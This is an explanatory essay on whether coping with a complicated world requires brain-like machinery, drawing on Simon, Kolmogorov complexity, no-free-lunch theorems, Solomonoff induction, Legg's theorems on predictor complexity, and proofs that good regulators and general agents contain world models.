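# Does a complicated world require a brain-like machine, and how large is the space of possible designs?

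## The two questions and the terms they need

General intelligence is the ability to reach many different goals in many different environments, including unfamiliar ones. It is a matter of degree. A system's environment is everything outside it that it senses, predicts and acts on, and the environments people cope with are very complicated. That raises two questions. The first is what internal design a system needs to cope with a complicated environment, and in particular whether it needs machinery like the brain's. The second is how an engineer, or a blind process such as evolution, could find a design that works among an enormous number of possible ones.

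### How much of the world has to be inside

Herbert Simon, an economist who helped to found AI research, discussed internal design in *The Psychology of Thinking* using the example of an ant crossing a beach towards its nest. The ant angles up a dune, goes round a pebble and stops to meet another ant. Its path is irregular and hard to describe. Simon attributed that complexity to the surface of the beach, not to the ant. He imagined an ant-sized machine with a few simple rules (climb a steep slope obliquely, go round what is too high to climb) and asked how differently it would behave from the ant. He hypothesised that an ant, "viewed as a behaving system, is quite simple". He granted that its cells are complex, but thought this detail might hardly matter to its behaviour on the beach.

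Real ants carry more than a few rules. *Cataglyphis* desert ants take their bearings from the sky and measure distance by their strides, according to *Re-Visiting of Plentiful Food Sources and Food Search Strategies in Desert Ants*. They combine the two into a running estimate of the direction and distance home, however much they meander. Spehr, Eschenhagen and Knaden (2026), in *Context-dependent influence of path integration on nest plume following in desert ants*, report that a homing ant ignores plumes of carbon dioxide from nests along the way until this estimate puts it near its own nest, which keeps it out of foreign nests. So the ant does hold some information about the world, though a direction and a distance are far less than a map of the desert.

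Simon then put "man" in place of "ant" and claimed that a thinking person is simple too. He hedged the claim by counting a person's memory as part of the environment rather than part of the person. A reader who counts memory as part of the person reaches the opposite conclusion, because a lifetime of stored facts and skills is complex.

### Architecture and learned content

A system's architecture is its fixed organisation: its parts, their connections and its learning rule. Its learned content is what it acquires from data or experience. In a neural network, a program made of many simple connected units, the architecture includes the layout of the units and the rule for adjusting their connections, while the strengths of the connections (the weights) are learned content. *Thoughts on Architecture* (Rosenbloom, 2023) traces the distinction back to buildings, where the walls stay put and the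 furniture changes, and summarises it as system = architecture + variations. What counts as architecture depends on which part of a system is being described. A program is variable content relative to the computer that runs it, but fixed architecture relative to the data it processes.

In these terms, Simon claims that the human architecture is simple and the learned content is complex. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of machine learning by trial and error, takes a similar view in his essay on the *bitter lesson*. He argues that the contents of minds are endlessly complex because the outside world is, so designers should build in only the general methods that can find and capture that complexity. Learned content has a limit, though. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) cites Javed and Sutton's "big world hypothesis", which holds that an agent is often orders of magnitude smaller than its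 environment. Such an agent cannot store everything, so it has to choose what to keep and what to forget.

### Measuring complexity

Proving things about complicated objects requires a measure of complexity. The usual one is Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces a given object.

- 01010101010101010101010101010101
- 11010001011100100011110100101100

A program can produce the regular string by printing "01" sixteen times. The irregular string looks like a record of coin flips, and unless it has a hidden pattern, a program can do little better than contain all 32 digits. At this length, the two programs differ little in size because the instructions take up so much of each. With a million digits, the program for the regular string is barely longer than before, while the program for the random one grows to about a million bits. Changing the programming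 language changes these lengths by at most a fixed amount. No program can compute the exact length of the shortest program for every string, but any successful compression gives an upper bound.

Most strings resemble the irregular one. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) gives the standard bound. The chance that a random string has a program at least *k* bits shorter than the string is at most 2^(1−*k*), so at most one string in 512 has a program ten or more bits shorter.

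The measure differs from the everyday meaning of "complicated" in two ways. Pure noise scores highest, although it contains nothing to learn. The measure also counts the length of a program but not its running time, so a world with short laws can score low and still be very hard to predict in practice.

### The argument for brain-like machinery

The argument that general intelligence needs a brain-like machine has three steps.

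1. A general intelligence must handle many complicated environments.
2. Handling them demands certain internal capacities, such as memory, prediction and planning.
3. Only brain-like machinery supplies those capacities.

Step 1 is close to a definition. *Is “general intelligence” a meaningful concept?*, a page on If Anyone Builds It, the companion site to a book about the dangers of AI, calls an intelligence more general when it can "predict and steer" in a wider range of environments. The page acknowledges that there is no mature formal theory of generality and no settled way to count environments or grade their difficulty.

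The same page has an example that helps with step 2. Alice moves to a new town and memorises the routes she needs, while Beth studies a map. Alice may be quicker on her own routes, but Beth can drive to places she has never been, avoid a traffic jam or lay out streets for another town. Wide competence seems to require something like Beth's map, but the example doesn't prove that it does. Two theorems are relevant to this step. One concerns whether a good predictor of a complicated world must itself be complicated, and the other whether a general agent must contain a model of its world.

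Neither theorem applies to step 3, a claim about what exists or could exist. The evidence on that step comes from actual systems: the differently built brains of birds, mammals and octopuses, large language models (the systems behind chatbots), and the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, a brain-inspired network that researchers have tested part by part. What these cases show depends on what "brain-like" means.

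### Three levels of resemblance

The neuroscientist David Marr proposed that any information-processing system can be described at several levels. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) illustrates them with sorting. We can describe what the system does (it puts items in order), what procedure it uses (bubble sort, merge sort or quick sort), and what physically carries out the procedure (a laptop, or a person with a stack of index cards). A machine can likewise resemble the brain in what it does, in the procedure it uses, or in what physically carries out that procedure.

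A machine is brain-like in function if it solves the same tasks as a brain. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, meets this definition, but only for chess. It did so even though it chose its moves by examining millions of positions a second, which no human player does.

Two systems resemble each other in organisation when they are divided into the same parts and steps. Convolutional neural networks, long the standard design for recognising images, partly resemble the brain in this way. *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test* (2025) lists principles of neural computation that these networks share with the brain, including a step that scales each unit's response by the activity of its neighbours and another that keeps only the strongest response in a group.

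A machine resembles a brain in mechanism if it uses the same physical or cellular processes. Spiking neural networks imitate these processes by sending brief pulses between units, as nerve cells do, and the timing of the pulses changes the strength of the connections.

*On Benchmarking Human-Like Intelligence in Machines* (2025) points out that a machine can be human-like at one level without being so at the others. "Brain-like machinery is required" is therefore three claims, about function, organisation and mechanism. The claim about function is nearly empty, since anything with general intelligence must by definition do the sort of thing brains do, and any design may qualify. The claim about organisation is a real constraint, and one generally intelligent system with a different division into parts would refute it. The claim about mechanism is stronger in one respect, because it rules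 out even a program that faithfully copied the brain's organisation on ordinary chips. Simon's remark that the ant's cells may not matter to its behaviour is a reason to doubt the claim about mechanism.

The easiest mistake in this argument is to treat support for one claim as support for another. A proof that every general agent must plan, for example, would be a result about function, and would leave open whether the planner has a cortex, or even cells. The philosopher Aaron Sloman expects no single right architecture, because biological diversity already shows many succeeding in different ways. On the other side, *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) warns that it is very hard to predict which properties of the brain are critical. The paper is about safety, but the difficulty is general, so a designer who copies only the high-level scheme may leave out something that matters.

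The levels are also less distinct than the sorting example suggests. Marr's scheme has rivals, and *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) notes that the distinction between procedure and physical realisation is less clear in neural networks. Whether a network is "organised like" a brain will sometimes be a judgement call.

### The argument from the size of the design space

Even if many kinds of machine could do the job, someone or something still has to find one. The argument that finding one is hopeless also has three steps.

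1. The design space, meaning the set of all architectures a search could consider under a stated way of describing them, is vast.
2. Adequate designs, those that reach a stated level of ability within a stated budget of data and computation, are rare in it.
3. So an unguided search will fail.

Step 1 is easy to accept. In *AI-GAs*, a paper on algorithms that would produce general AI, Clune (2019) estimates that a hand-built general intelligence may need dozens or hundreds of building blocks. Even if each block can only be present or absent, sixty blocks allow 2^60 combinations, about a billion billion.

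The size of a design space differs from its density, which is the fraction of designs that are adequate, and from the effort needed to search it. A search that draws designs at random needs, on average, one divided by the density tries. If one design in a thousand is adequate, that is about a thousand tries, whether the space holds a million designs or a trillion. *The Universe of Minds* (Yampolskiy, 2014) equates minds with software and proves that the number of possible minds is infinite, but this settles little for the same reason. Density rises if the required ability drops or the budget grows, and it also depends on how designs are described.

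The number of tries a search needs can also change while the density of solutions stays the same. Simon (1962), in *The Architecture of Complexity*, imagines a safe with ten dials, each with a hundred settings. Only one of the 100^10 combinations opens it, so a blind search tries about half of them on average, or fifty billion billion. If the safe is defective and each dial clicks at its correct setting, a burglar can solve the dials one at a time, at about fifty tries each. The average total falls to about five hundred tries, although the space is as large as before and the correct combination is as rare.

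Partial progress can also help by surviving interruptions. Simon's other example is a pair of watchmakers, Tempus and Hora, whose watches have a thousand parts. When a phone call interrupts Tempus, his unfinished watch falls to pieces. Hora builds stable units of ten parts, so he loses only the unit he is working on. If the chance of interruption at each part is one in a hundred, Tempus takes about four thousand times as long as Hora to finish a watch. Simon thought that the watch example understates the time saved and that the safe example may overstate it, and he did not claim to know which was the better model of evolution.

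The difficulty of the search then depends on whether design spaces click, meaning that a searcher can tell when one part is right before solving the rest. Clune gives a reason to doubt that they do, which is that building blocks interact, so a version of one block may work well with some blocks and badly with others. In a safe like that, a dial would click only if several others were already right, and a searcher could not solve them separately. Yet Clune also regards evolution as proof that a very unintelligent process can produce general intelligence, using an enormous amount of computation. The record of evolution and the results of automated architecture search, in which a program looks for good network designs, are evidence about density and about how much computation a search needs. There are also two arguments that the search must fail, but the size of the space is not enough to establish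 that.

### Inductive bias and the no-free-lunch theorem

Many patterns fit the same observations, so data alone never settle what comes next. Every learner therefore needs an inductive bias, a built-in preference for some of those patterns over others. The no-free-lunch theorem, which David Wolpert published in the 1990s, holds that no learner beats another when averaged over all possible problems. People often raise it here because it seems to show that no design is better than any other.

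In *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021) illustrate the theorems with an example about oatmeal. On each of three mornings, somebody predicts whether the day's bowl will be tasty, using only the earlier mornings. There are eight possible histories and 128 possible prediction rules. Under any rule, the eight histories produce each of the eight possible patterns of hits and misses once. Every rule is therefore always right in one history, wrong once in three, wrong twice in three and always wrong in one, so its average error across the eight histories is one half. This is true of both "expect the same as yesterday" and "expect the opposite".

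The theorem's average gives all eight histories equal weight, so after two tasty bowls the third is still equally likely to be tasty or not, and the past carries no information about the future. Sterkenburg and Grünwald object that nothing justifies this weighting and that it amounts to assuming that learning is impossible. They read the theorem as showing only that no learner that works from data alone succeeds everywhere, and that each one has a bias that suits some worlds and not others.

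Whether one bias can suit much of the actual world is an empirical question. Goldblum and colleagues argue that it can, because real data are far more compressible than random data and neural networks favour simple patterns. They reshaped tables of advertising clicks and flight delays into images and gave them to convolutional networks built for vision, which still favoured the true labels over random ones. GPT-3, an OpenAI language model from 2020, favoured number sequences with short descriptions. So did untrained language models with random weights, which cannot have learned the preference. The sequence tests measure simplicity only relative to small languages that the researchers devised for them, but they do suggest that a useful bias can come with an architecture that nobody copied from a brain.

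## A theorem that good predictors of complicated worlds must be complicated

The second step of the argument for brain-like machinery is that coping with complicated environments demands certain internal capacities. Prediction is the easiest of these to study mathematically, because a predictor can be treated as a program and its complexity measured in bits. In *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006), Shane Legg proved that no predictor a computer can run can both be defined in a few lines and cope with every world that a computer program could generate. Two famous designs do both, but no computer can run them.

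### Two short designs that no computer can run

Ray Solomonoff, a founder of the mathematical theory of AI, published a universal method of prediction in 1964. The task is to predict the next symbol in a stream of 0s and 1s, and the method takes into account every program that could have produced the stream so far. Özkural (2011), in *Diverse Consequences of Algorithmic Probability*, explains how much each program counts by imagining that somebody writes programs by tossing a fair coin for each bit. A given program *p* with a length of |*p*| bits then turns up with probability 2^(−|*p*|). The probability of a string *x* is the sum of these weights over all programs whose output begins with *x*:

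P(*x*) = Σ 2^(−|*p*|)

To predict the next symbol, the method compares P(*x*0) with P(*x*1). Suppose only two programs fit the stream so far, one of 10 bits that continues with 1 and one of 13 bits that continues with 0. The shorter program has eight times the weight of the longer one, so the method gives 1 a probability of 8/9.

Suppose the stream comes from a source whose probabilities some program can compute, and the shortest such program has *k* bits. If we square the difference between the method's predicted probability of a 1 and the true probability at each step, the expected sum of these squares over the endless stream is at most about 0.35*k*. For a source of 1,000 bits, that is about 350. Because the sum is finite, the predictions must eventually become accurate. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) gives a related bound for all predictors, including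 those that no computer could run. On average, none can outperform the universal predictor by more than roughly the complexity of the source.

Marcus Hutter's AIXI extends Solomonoff's method from prediction to reinforcement learning, where an agent acts to collect as much reward as possible. AIXI weights every program that could be its environment the way Solomonoff's method does. It then calculates the weighted average reward that each possible plan would bring across those programs, takes the first action of the best plan, and repeats the calculation after the next observation.

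Neither design can run on a computer, because both depend on what every program will eventually do. A program that has produced nothing for a million steps may produce a symbol at the next step or run forever without producing one, and no general procedure can determine which. A computer can approximate the answer by running more programs for longer, but Sterkenburg (2026) points out in *Solomonoff induction* that somebody has to decide when to stop and use the current approximation. If a program makes that decision, the result is a computable predictor that is no longer universal. The computation would also take prohibitively long. Özkural estimates that the best-known general search method would need about 2^400 times the running time of the right program to find a 400-bit source.

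The short definitions also omit the programming language in which the programs are written. Sterkenburg notes that if two versions of Solomonoff's method use different languages, the probabilities they give the same sequence can differ by any factor. The long-run guarantees hold for both versions, but a designer who wants good early predictions has to choose the language well, and that choice is an inductive bias.

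### Legg's result for computable predictors

Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, asked whether a computable predictor could be nearly as short and as general. In his setup, a program generates an endless string of 0s and 1s, and the predictor guesses each symbol from the ones before it. He made the task as easy as he could by giving the predictor unlimited time, memory and data, and by counting a sequence as learned if the predictor eventually stops making mistakes, however many it made before.

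On these terms, a very simple predictor can learn some very complicated sequences (Lemma 3.2). One example is a sequence of a million random digits followed by 0s forever. The shortest program for this sequence has about a million bits, but a predictor that always guesses 0 makes no mistakes after the millionth symbol. A slightly more complicated predictor that looks for repetition can learn any endlessly repeated block, however long or random.

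Every predictor, however, guesses wrong every time on some sequence that is about as simple as the predictor itself (Lemma 3.3). The proof builds this sequence by running the predictor and writing down the opposite of each guess. If the predictor guesses whichever symbol has been more common so far, and 0 if there is a tie, the sequence is 1, 0, 1, 0, and so on.

| Sequence so far | Guess | Next symbol |
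|---|---|---|
| (nothing) | 0, by the tie rule | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 0, by the tie rule | 1 |
| 101 | 1 | 0 |
| 1010 | 0, by the tie rule | 1 |

The recipe produces 101010..., and the majority predictor gets every symbol wrong, although a child could continue the pattern. Replacing the predictor only changes which sequence causes the failure. A predictor that starts with 1 and then always guesses the opposite of the last symbol gets all of 101010... right. For this predictor, however, the recipe produces 000000..., which the majority predictor would have got right from the start.

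The defeating sequence is simple because a program for it needs only the predictor and a short, fixed-length instruction to reverse each guess. Random guessing doesn't help, because the program can choose whichever symbol the predictor is less likely to guess, which holds the predictor's success rate to about one half. The philosopher Hilary Putnam used the same kind of argument in 1963 against Rudolf Carnap's attempt at a formal logic of induction. As Sterkenburg presents Putnam's argument, no computable method can eventually detect every computable pattern.

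Legg's main result (Theorem 4.3) follows from Lemma 3.3, which shows that every predictor fails to learn some sequence that is at most a fixed number of bits more complex than the predictor itself. If a predictor learns every sequence of complexity up to *n*, the sequence it fails to learn must have a complexity greater than *n*. The predictor's own complexity must therefore be at least *n* minus that fixed number. For example, a program that learns every sequence with a description of up to a million bits must itself be at least about a million bits long.

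Legg extends the conclusion to reinforcement learning, because an agent that chooses actions for their future rewards has to predict those rewards. So very powerful computable agents must also be complex, and AIXI can have a short definition only because it is not computable.

### What the theorem asks of a machine

The complexity that the theorem requires need not resemble a brain. Lemma 4.2 describes a predictor that is only slightly longer than the minimum. Some programs of up to *n* bits generate endless sequences and others get stuck. The predictor stores *h*, the number that generate endless sequences. To make a prediction, it runs all the programs side by side until *h* of them have produced enough symbols, then finds one whose output matches the sequence so far and copies its next symbol. Eventually only the *h* endless programs can produce enough symbols, and those that generate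 a different sequence no longer match.

For *n* = 1,000, storing *h* takes about 1,021 bits, and the rest of the program is a short routine whose length does not depend on *n*, so nearly all the complexity is in one long number. This design has no cortex, no division into perception and memory, and no plan. It meets Legg's bound almost exactly, so the bound is not evidence for brain-like organisation or mechanism.

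The number *h* is part of the predictor's architecture, not something it learns. The predictor already has unlimited data, so if it could work out *h* from its observations, the designer would not have to supply it. A short program cannot calculate *h* either, because that would make the whole design a short predictor, contradicting Theorem 4.3. The theorem seems to conflict on this point with Simon and Sutton, who put the complexity in what a system learns.

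The conflict mostly disappears because Theorem 4.3 concerns a predictor that learns *every* sequence up to a given complexity *n*, and general intelligence, which is a matter of degree, does not require that. People can't do it either, except perhaps for very low values of *n*. An agent has to cope only with the actual world, and the theorem does not directly establish how complex a predictor of a single world must be. However, Legg did prove that some individual sequences can be learned only by complex predictors (Theorem 6.1). If our world were like one of those, a simple predictor would fail in it.

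Lemma 6.2 gives a strong reason to think that it is not. Legg constructed a single short predictor that learns every sequence for which some program, from some point on, generates the *n*th symbol in fewer than 2^*n* steps. At the 300th symbol this limit allows about 10^90 steps, far more than the roughly 10^78 atoms in the universe (Lin, Tegmark and Rolnick, 2016, *Why does deep and cheap learning work so well?*). Only a sequence that keeps exceeding the limit can require a complex predictor. If ordinary physical processes produce what we observe, and a computer could simulate them in anything like a reasonable number of steps, then a short program could in principle learn to predict it.

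The short program is useless in practice, because after *n* symbols it runs every program of up to *n* bits for 2^(*n*+1) steps each. For a sequence of only 100 symbols, that is more than 10^60 steps. The program is short because it replaces knowledge with computation. A machine that has to answer in seconds cannot do this, and may need a much longer program full of shortcuts. Legg wrote that a more realistic theory would probably have to limit both the sequences and the predictors, and take account of how fast a predictor learns, which would make the analysis much harder. His theorem therefore doesn't establish how complicated a *fast* predictor of *our* world has to be.

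Another of Legg's results limits how engineers could find a powerful predictor. For any consistent system of axioms rich enough to express the claim, there is a level of complexity above which nobody can prove that any particular program learns all sequences up to that level, even though such programs exist. If there were such proofs, a short program could search for one, stop at the first it found and print the predictor. The complex predictor would then have a short description, which is impossible. Legg estimated the limit to be on the order of 1,000 bits. He concluded that work on very general predictors must at some point become mainly experimental. Engineers can still find a good predictor by trial and error if they do not insist on proving that it is fully general.

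### Why the actual world is easier to predict

Lin and colleagues argue that our world suits simple learners. For example, a black-and-white photograph with a million pixels and 256 shades of grey is one of 256^1,000,000 possible pictures. A complete list of how likely each picture is to show a cat would have that many entries. Yet neural networks with only thousands or millions of adjustable numbers, or parameters, sort cats from dogs quite well. This is possible only if the pictures and questions we care about are a tiny and unusually orderly fraction of the possible ones.

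The authors trace this order to physics and illustrate it with a microphone that records air pressure at *n* successive moments. The aim is a formula for how probable any given recording is. With no restrictions, the formula could need infinitely many parameters. Three common features of physical laws reduce the number, shown here for 1,000 readings:

- If the formula contains no terms more complicated than products of two readings, it needs (*n*+1)(*n*+2)/2 parameters, or 501,501.
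- If, in addition, only neighbouring moments affect each other directly, it needs 2*n*, or 2,000.
- If the same rule also applies at every moment, it needs 3.

Lin and colleagues also argue for networks with many layers. Complicated things in nature often arise through a series of simpler steps, and a deep network can undo those steps one at a time. Depth can greatly reduce the number of units needed. A network with a single layer between input and output needs at least 2^20 units, about a million, to multiply 20 numbers together, while a deep network that multiplies two numbers at a time needs roughly 80.

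This argument concerns what networks can represent efficiently, and it leaves open whether training will find the right parameters. According to the paper, simple laws do not guarantee simple data, which may be "a mess" if an observer sees only some of the variables or sees them scrambled together. Most real-world observers see only some of them.

In *DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions*, Batterman and Woodward (2025) agree that the explanation for the networks' success lies largely in the data, but they find more intricate order there. In photographs, neighbouring pixels tend to have similar brightness except at the edges of objects, and the statistics look much the same at different magnifications. With a collaborator, they also examined handwritten digits and found that the chance that two pixels a set distance apart are both white did little to separate the digits, while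 the corresponding chance for three pixels began to distinguish sevens from fours. This counts against the simplest version of the physics argument, in which relations between pairs are enough, but not against the broader claim that the data have structure that a network of moderate size can find.

They also report that networks tend to do worse on tables of data, which lack the smoothness of images. This is compatible with the finding by Goldblum's team that vision networks can learn from tables of clicks and flights, because a network can do far better than chance on tables and still do worse on them than on images.

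Goldblum and colleagues also measured the order in the data directly. They trained networks to predict the labels in a dataset, then used each network to compress those labels, counting the network as part of the compressed file. For most of the tabular datasets they tried, the file was much smaller than the plain list of labels. Random labels can almost never be compressed this way. Goldblum and colleagues also proved that when labels are random, no classifier of limited size can do appreciably better than guessing once the dataset is large enough. Like Legg's theorem, this result sets a minimum size in bits for a successful predictor, but it applies to data that the real world seldom produces.

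There are some regularities that no practical learner can learn. Lin and colleagues mention that cryptographers deliberately produce patterns that look random. A short program can generate such a pattern quickly, so Legg's short predictor would eventually learn it, but if the cipher is good, learning the pattern takes astronomical computing power.

Recent work has begun to connect results about unlimited computation to predictors with realistic limits. *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (2026) shows that efficient sequence prediction is possible if there is a feasible way to estimate *time-bounded* Kolmogorov complexity, which takes into account how long a program runs as well as how long it is. The existence of good ciphers is a reason to doubt that such estimates are feasible for all data. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026) examines predictors that stay close to Solomonoff's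 on average. In the worst case, such a predictor's error on a particular source can grow almost exponentially with the source's complexity. This is probably because complicated sources have tiny weights in the average, so neglecting them barely increases the average error. A network that imitates Solomonoff's method well on average may therefore still fail badly in a complicated world.

### A compact learner or a large toolbox

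If the actual world is regular but computation is limited, a capable system will still need a good deal of complexity somewhere. Researchers disagree about whether the designer has to build it in. Some expect a compact general learner that acquires its complexity from data, while others expect a large collection of specialised parts.

Sutton's *bitter lesson* is the best-known statement of the compact view. Its main support is the record of AI research, where general methods that exploit growing computing power have repeatedly overtaken systems with built-in human knowledge. Jacob Cannell applies a similar idea to the brain in *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine*. His universal learning machine starts with a mild preference for some programs over others, a measure of reward, and a learning algorithm, and it learns almost everything else in the adult mind.

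Cannell's best argument is that the human genome is too short to specify each connection in the brain. Genes can do this in an animal with a thousand neurons or fewer, but a human brain has about 100 trillion connections and the genome has only some three billion letters. The genes have to describe large areas through repeated patterns, so an area with 200 million neurons may need no longer a description than a small one. He adds that short designs are exponentially easier to find, because each extra bit that has to be right doubles the expected number of tries in a blind search. Evolution would therefore tend to find a compact learner long before an elaborate set of specialized tools with the same abilities.

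He also cites a 2000 experiment in which Sharma and colleagues rerouted ferrets' visual pathways into the part of the cortex that normally handles sound. That area developed the feature detectors typical of visual cortex, and the ferrets could see with it, though not as well as with a normal visual cortex. The experiment is good evidence that one patch of cortex can do another's job, but weaker evidence that the whole brain is one uniform learner. Cannell himself divides the brain into six main subsystems with different roles. He also acknowledges that cortical areas have nearly the same layout in different people, which seems to favour the toolbox.

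Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis defend the toolbox in *Insights for AI from the Human Mind*. They note that the brain has more than 150 distinguishable areas and hundreds, possibly thousands, of types of neuron, and they expect any theory that reduces intelligence to a single principle to fail. Even a small skill may use several mechanisms. Marcus and the psychologist Steven Pinker argued from children's errors that English speakers form "walked" by a rule and retrieve "sang" from a network of associations. Marcus and Davis's strongest argument is that innate knowledge makes learning more efficient. A learner that starts with nothing has to discover that the world contains lasting objects that move along continuous paths, while infants probably know this from birth. Marcus and Davis would therefore build in a basic grasp of time, space, causality and physical objects. Because they wrote when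 GPT-3 was new, their examples of what neural networks could not do are out of date, but the argument about efficiency does not depend on those examples.

Another argument for the toolbox comes from evolution. A creature with many spare parts that can connect in many ways has many routes to a useful new ability, so blind variation is less likely to get stuck. On this view, the spare parts use a lot of resources but make the next design easier to find. This directly answers Cannell's point about short designs, but neither side has measured which effect is larger.

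Evidence from adult brains is hard to use in this dispute, because a specialised part of an adult brain could have come from the genes or from learning. *Is General Intelligence “Compact”?*, an essay that compares the two views, cites people who can no longer tell faces apart after damage to one region of the brain but still recognise objects. People with a rare condition can recognise faces but not objects, so the adult brain evidently has separate machinery for faces. The essay also reports that babies of six months distinguish monkey faces about as well as human ones, and that by nine months they do better with human faces. It takes this narrowing as evidence against a general learner, but a general learner that adapted to the faces around it would show the same narrowing.

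A designer can also write a short recipe and get a finished system with a great many specialised parts, so a short description does not imply a uniform organisation. The same essay argues that AIXI, despite its short definition, is not compact in the essay's sense, because it combines a vast collection of separate programs. Goldblum and colleagues mention a vision network, close to the best of its time, whose architecture fits into 280 characters of code, not counting the software library that the code calls or the learned weights.

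A small experiment by Özkural shows how a learner can build such parts for itself. His program searched for short programs that solved simple mathematical problems, and it could reuse pieces of earlier solutions. It solved a series of six problems in 245 seconds, compared with 7,150 seconds when it could not learn from earlier problems. To raise a number to the fourth power, it twice applied the squaring function it had already found, which made that search 272 times faster. The problems were tiny, and the program had a well-designed programming language built in. Özkural leaves open whether a design as simple as AIXI could work in practice or would need a more elaborate architecture.

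The disagreement is then about which tools a learner must have at the start. If a system with a short, general design gained a working understanding of objects, space and causes from data alone, Marcus and Davis would be wrong about what designers have to build in. They could still be right that learning this way takes far more data than a child needs.

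## A theorem that general agents contain a model of their world

Legg's theorem sets a minimum size for a very general predictor, but such a predictor could consist almost entirely of one long number. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) identifies some of what an agent that pursues goals must contain. It proves that an observer can work out how an environment behaves from the choices a capable agent makes when given many different goals. The agent must therefore hold the information needed for a world model, which predicts the effects of actions. Earlier versions of this idea concerned much simpler devices, such as thermostats.

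### Regulators and their models

W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist, helped found cybernetics, the study of control in machines and animals. His law of requisite variety, from the 1950s, concerns how many responses a regulator needs. Suppose the weather leaves a room too cold by a whole number of degrees, from one to six, and a heater has to correct this. A heater with six settings, which add one to six degrees, can always bring the room to the right temperature. If the heater has only two settings, which add two and five degrees, the room may end up one degree too warm, exactly right or one degree too cold, even if the heater always uses the better setting. In general, if different disturbances lead to different outcomes under any one setting, the number of outcomes is at least the number of disturbances divided by the number of settings. Here that is 6/2, or three.

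The law concerns only how many responses a regulator has. A heater that picked one of its six settings at random would have enough variety but would be useless, because its choices would not depend on the weather. Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, tried to show that a good regulator must also be a model of what it regulates. They judged a regulator by the entropy of the outcomes, a measure of unpredictability that is zero when the outcome is always the same.

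Conant and Ashby's proof starts with a regulator that keeps the entropy of outcomes as low as possible. Suppose that in one state of the system it sometimes takes one action and sometimes another, and that the two actions lead to different outcomes. Choosing the action with the more common outcome more often would lower the entropy further, which is impossible. So all the actions the regulator takes in a given state must lead to the same outcome, and a simpler regulator could always take just one of them. The simplest of the best regulators therefore follows a fixed rule that assigns one action to each state. They called this rule a model, and concluded that a brain that regulates successfully and efficiently must learn by forming models of its environment.

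The six-setting heater has such a rule, a list of which setting goes with which temperature. Most people would expect more of a model, and Richens and colleagues point out that the rule may even assign the same action to every state. A commenter on John Wentworth's essay *Fixing the Good Regulator Theorem* imagines a city whose streets tend to fill with garbage. A regulator that tries to clear the garbage will sometimes fail, so the outcome varies, while one that does nothing gets the same filthy streets every time. By the 1970 definition, the regulator that does nothing is a good one and has a model of the city. Another commenter replied that "good" only meant good at keeping outcomes regular. Conant and Ashby also acknowledged that some equally successful regulators are not models, and described these as unnecessarily complex. Wentworth, quoted in *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good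 Regulator Theorem*, said that their paper may have "the most misleading title and summary I have ever seen" in mathematics.

Wentworth's repair gives the regulator its information in two stages. The regulator first receives some data about the system and stores what it needs, then later finds out which "game" it has to play. If every difference in what the data imply about the system would change the best move in some game, the regulator has to store all the relevant information in the data. A heater can make do with a list because it always plays the same game, but a regulator that might have to play any of many games needs something much closer to an ordinary model. Richens and colleagues also rely on a variety of tasks, but their proof is different.

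### The world as its own best model

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist, took the opposite view in *Intelligence without Representation* (1991). Richens and colleagues summarise his position as saying that the world is its own best model. An agent that keeps sensing and acting does not need an explicit internal description of its surroundings, because it can look at them directly. Simon's imaginary ant, for example, needs no map of the beach to go round a pebble.

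Engineers have since built many "model-free" agents, which learn what to do without a built-in component that predicts the results of their actions. Some handle a wide range of tasks. The theorem is meant to show that this approach cannot produce a generally intelligent agent that never learns how its world works. If it could, complicated environments would not require agents to have a world model.

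### What the theorem assumes

The environment in the theorem is a finite Markov process. It has a finite number of states, and the chance of each next state depends only on the current state and the agent's action. These chances, called transition probabilities, never change. The agent always sees which state it is in, has at least two actions to choose from, and can eventually get from any state to any other.

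A simple goal is to reach some state, either at the next step or eventually. Longer goals are sequences of these sub-goals, and a goal can also include alternatives. In the paper's example, a maintenance robot must either carry out a series of repairs on a machine or find an engineer and report the fault. The depth *n* of a goal is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence.

For every goal up to depth *n*, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − *δ* times the best achievable chance, where *δ* is its failure rate. If the best possible agent would succeed 80% of the time and *δ* is 0.25, this agent must succeed at least 60% of the time. The theorem also assumes that the agent never chooses at random. It makes no assumptions about the agent's architecture or training, or about whether its preferences are rational.

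### Reading probabilities from choices

The proof uses either-or goals. Suppose that pulling a lever opens a gate 70% of the time, and that an observer wants to find out this figure by setting goals for a perfect agent. The observer offers two alternatives:

- turn left, then pull the lever ten times and open the gate at most *k* times
- turn right, then pull the lever ten times and open the gate more than *k* times.

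The agent cannot influence the lever, so all it can do is pick the likelier alternative. Its first turn shows which one it picked. The observer repeats the question with different values of *k*.

| *k* | Chance of at most *k* openings | Chance of more than *k* openings | Agent's first move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15% | 85% | right |
| 6 | 35% | 65% | right |
| 7 | 62% | 38% | left |
| 8 | 85% | 15% | left |

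The agent switches from right to left at *k* = 7, so the observer estimates the probability as 7/10. The observer can recover the environment's table of transition probabilities by doing the same for every state, action and next state.

A less capable agent gives a less precise estimate. An agent with a failure rate of 0.5 may pick an alternative that is only half as likely as the other. It could then switch at six, seven or eight, so the estimate could be anything from 0.6 to 0.8. Longer goals make the estimate more precise, because the share of successes in a thousand pulls is usually much closer to 70% than the share in ten. A goal with ten pulls has a depth of 21, because it has one sub-goal for the first turn and two for each pull.

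These goals also show where Brooks's approach stops working. An agent can find out how the gate behaves by trying the lever, but it has to turn left or right before its first pull. If it has never learned how often the lever works, it cannot find out by looking at the lever.

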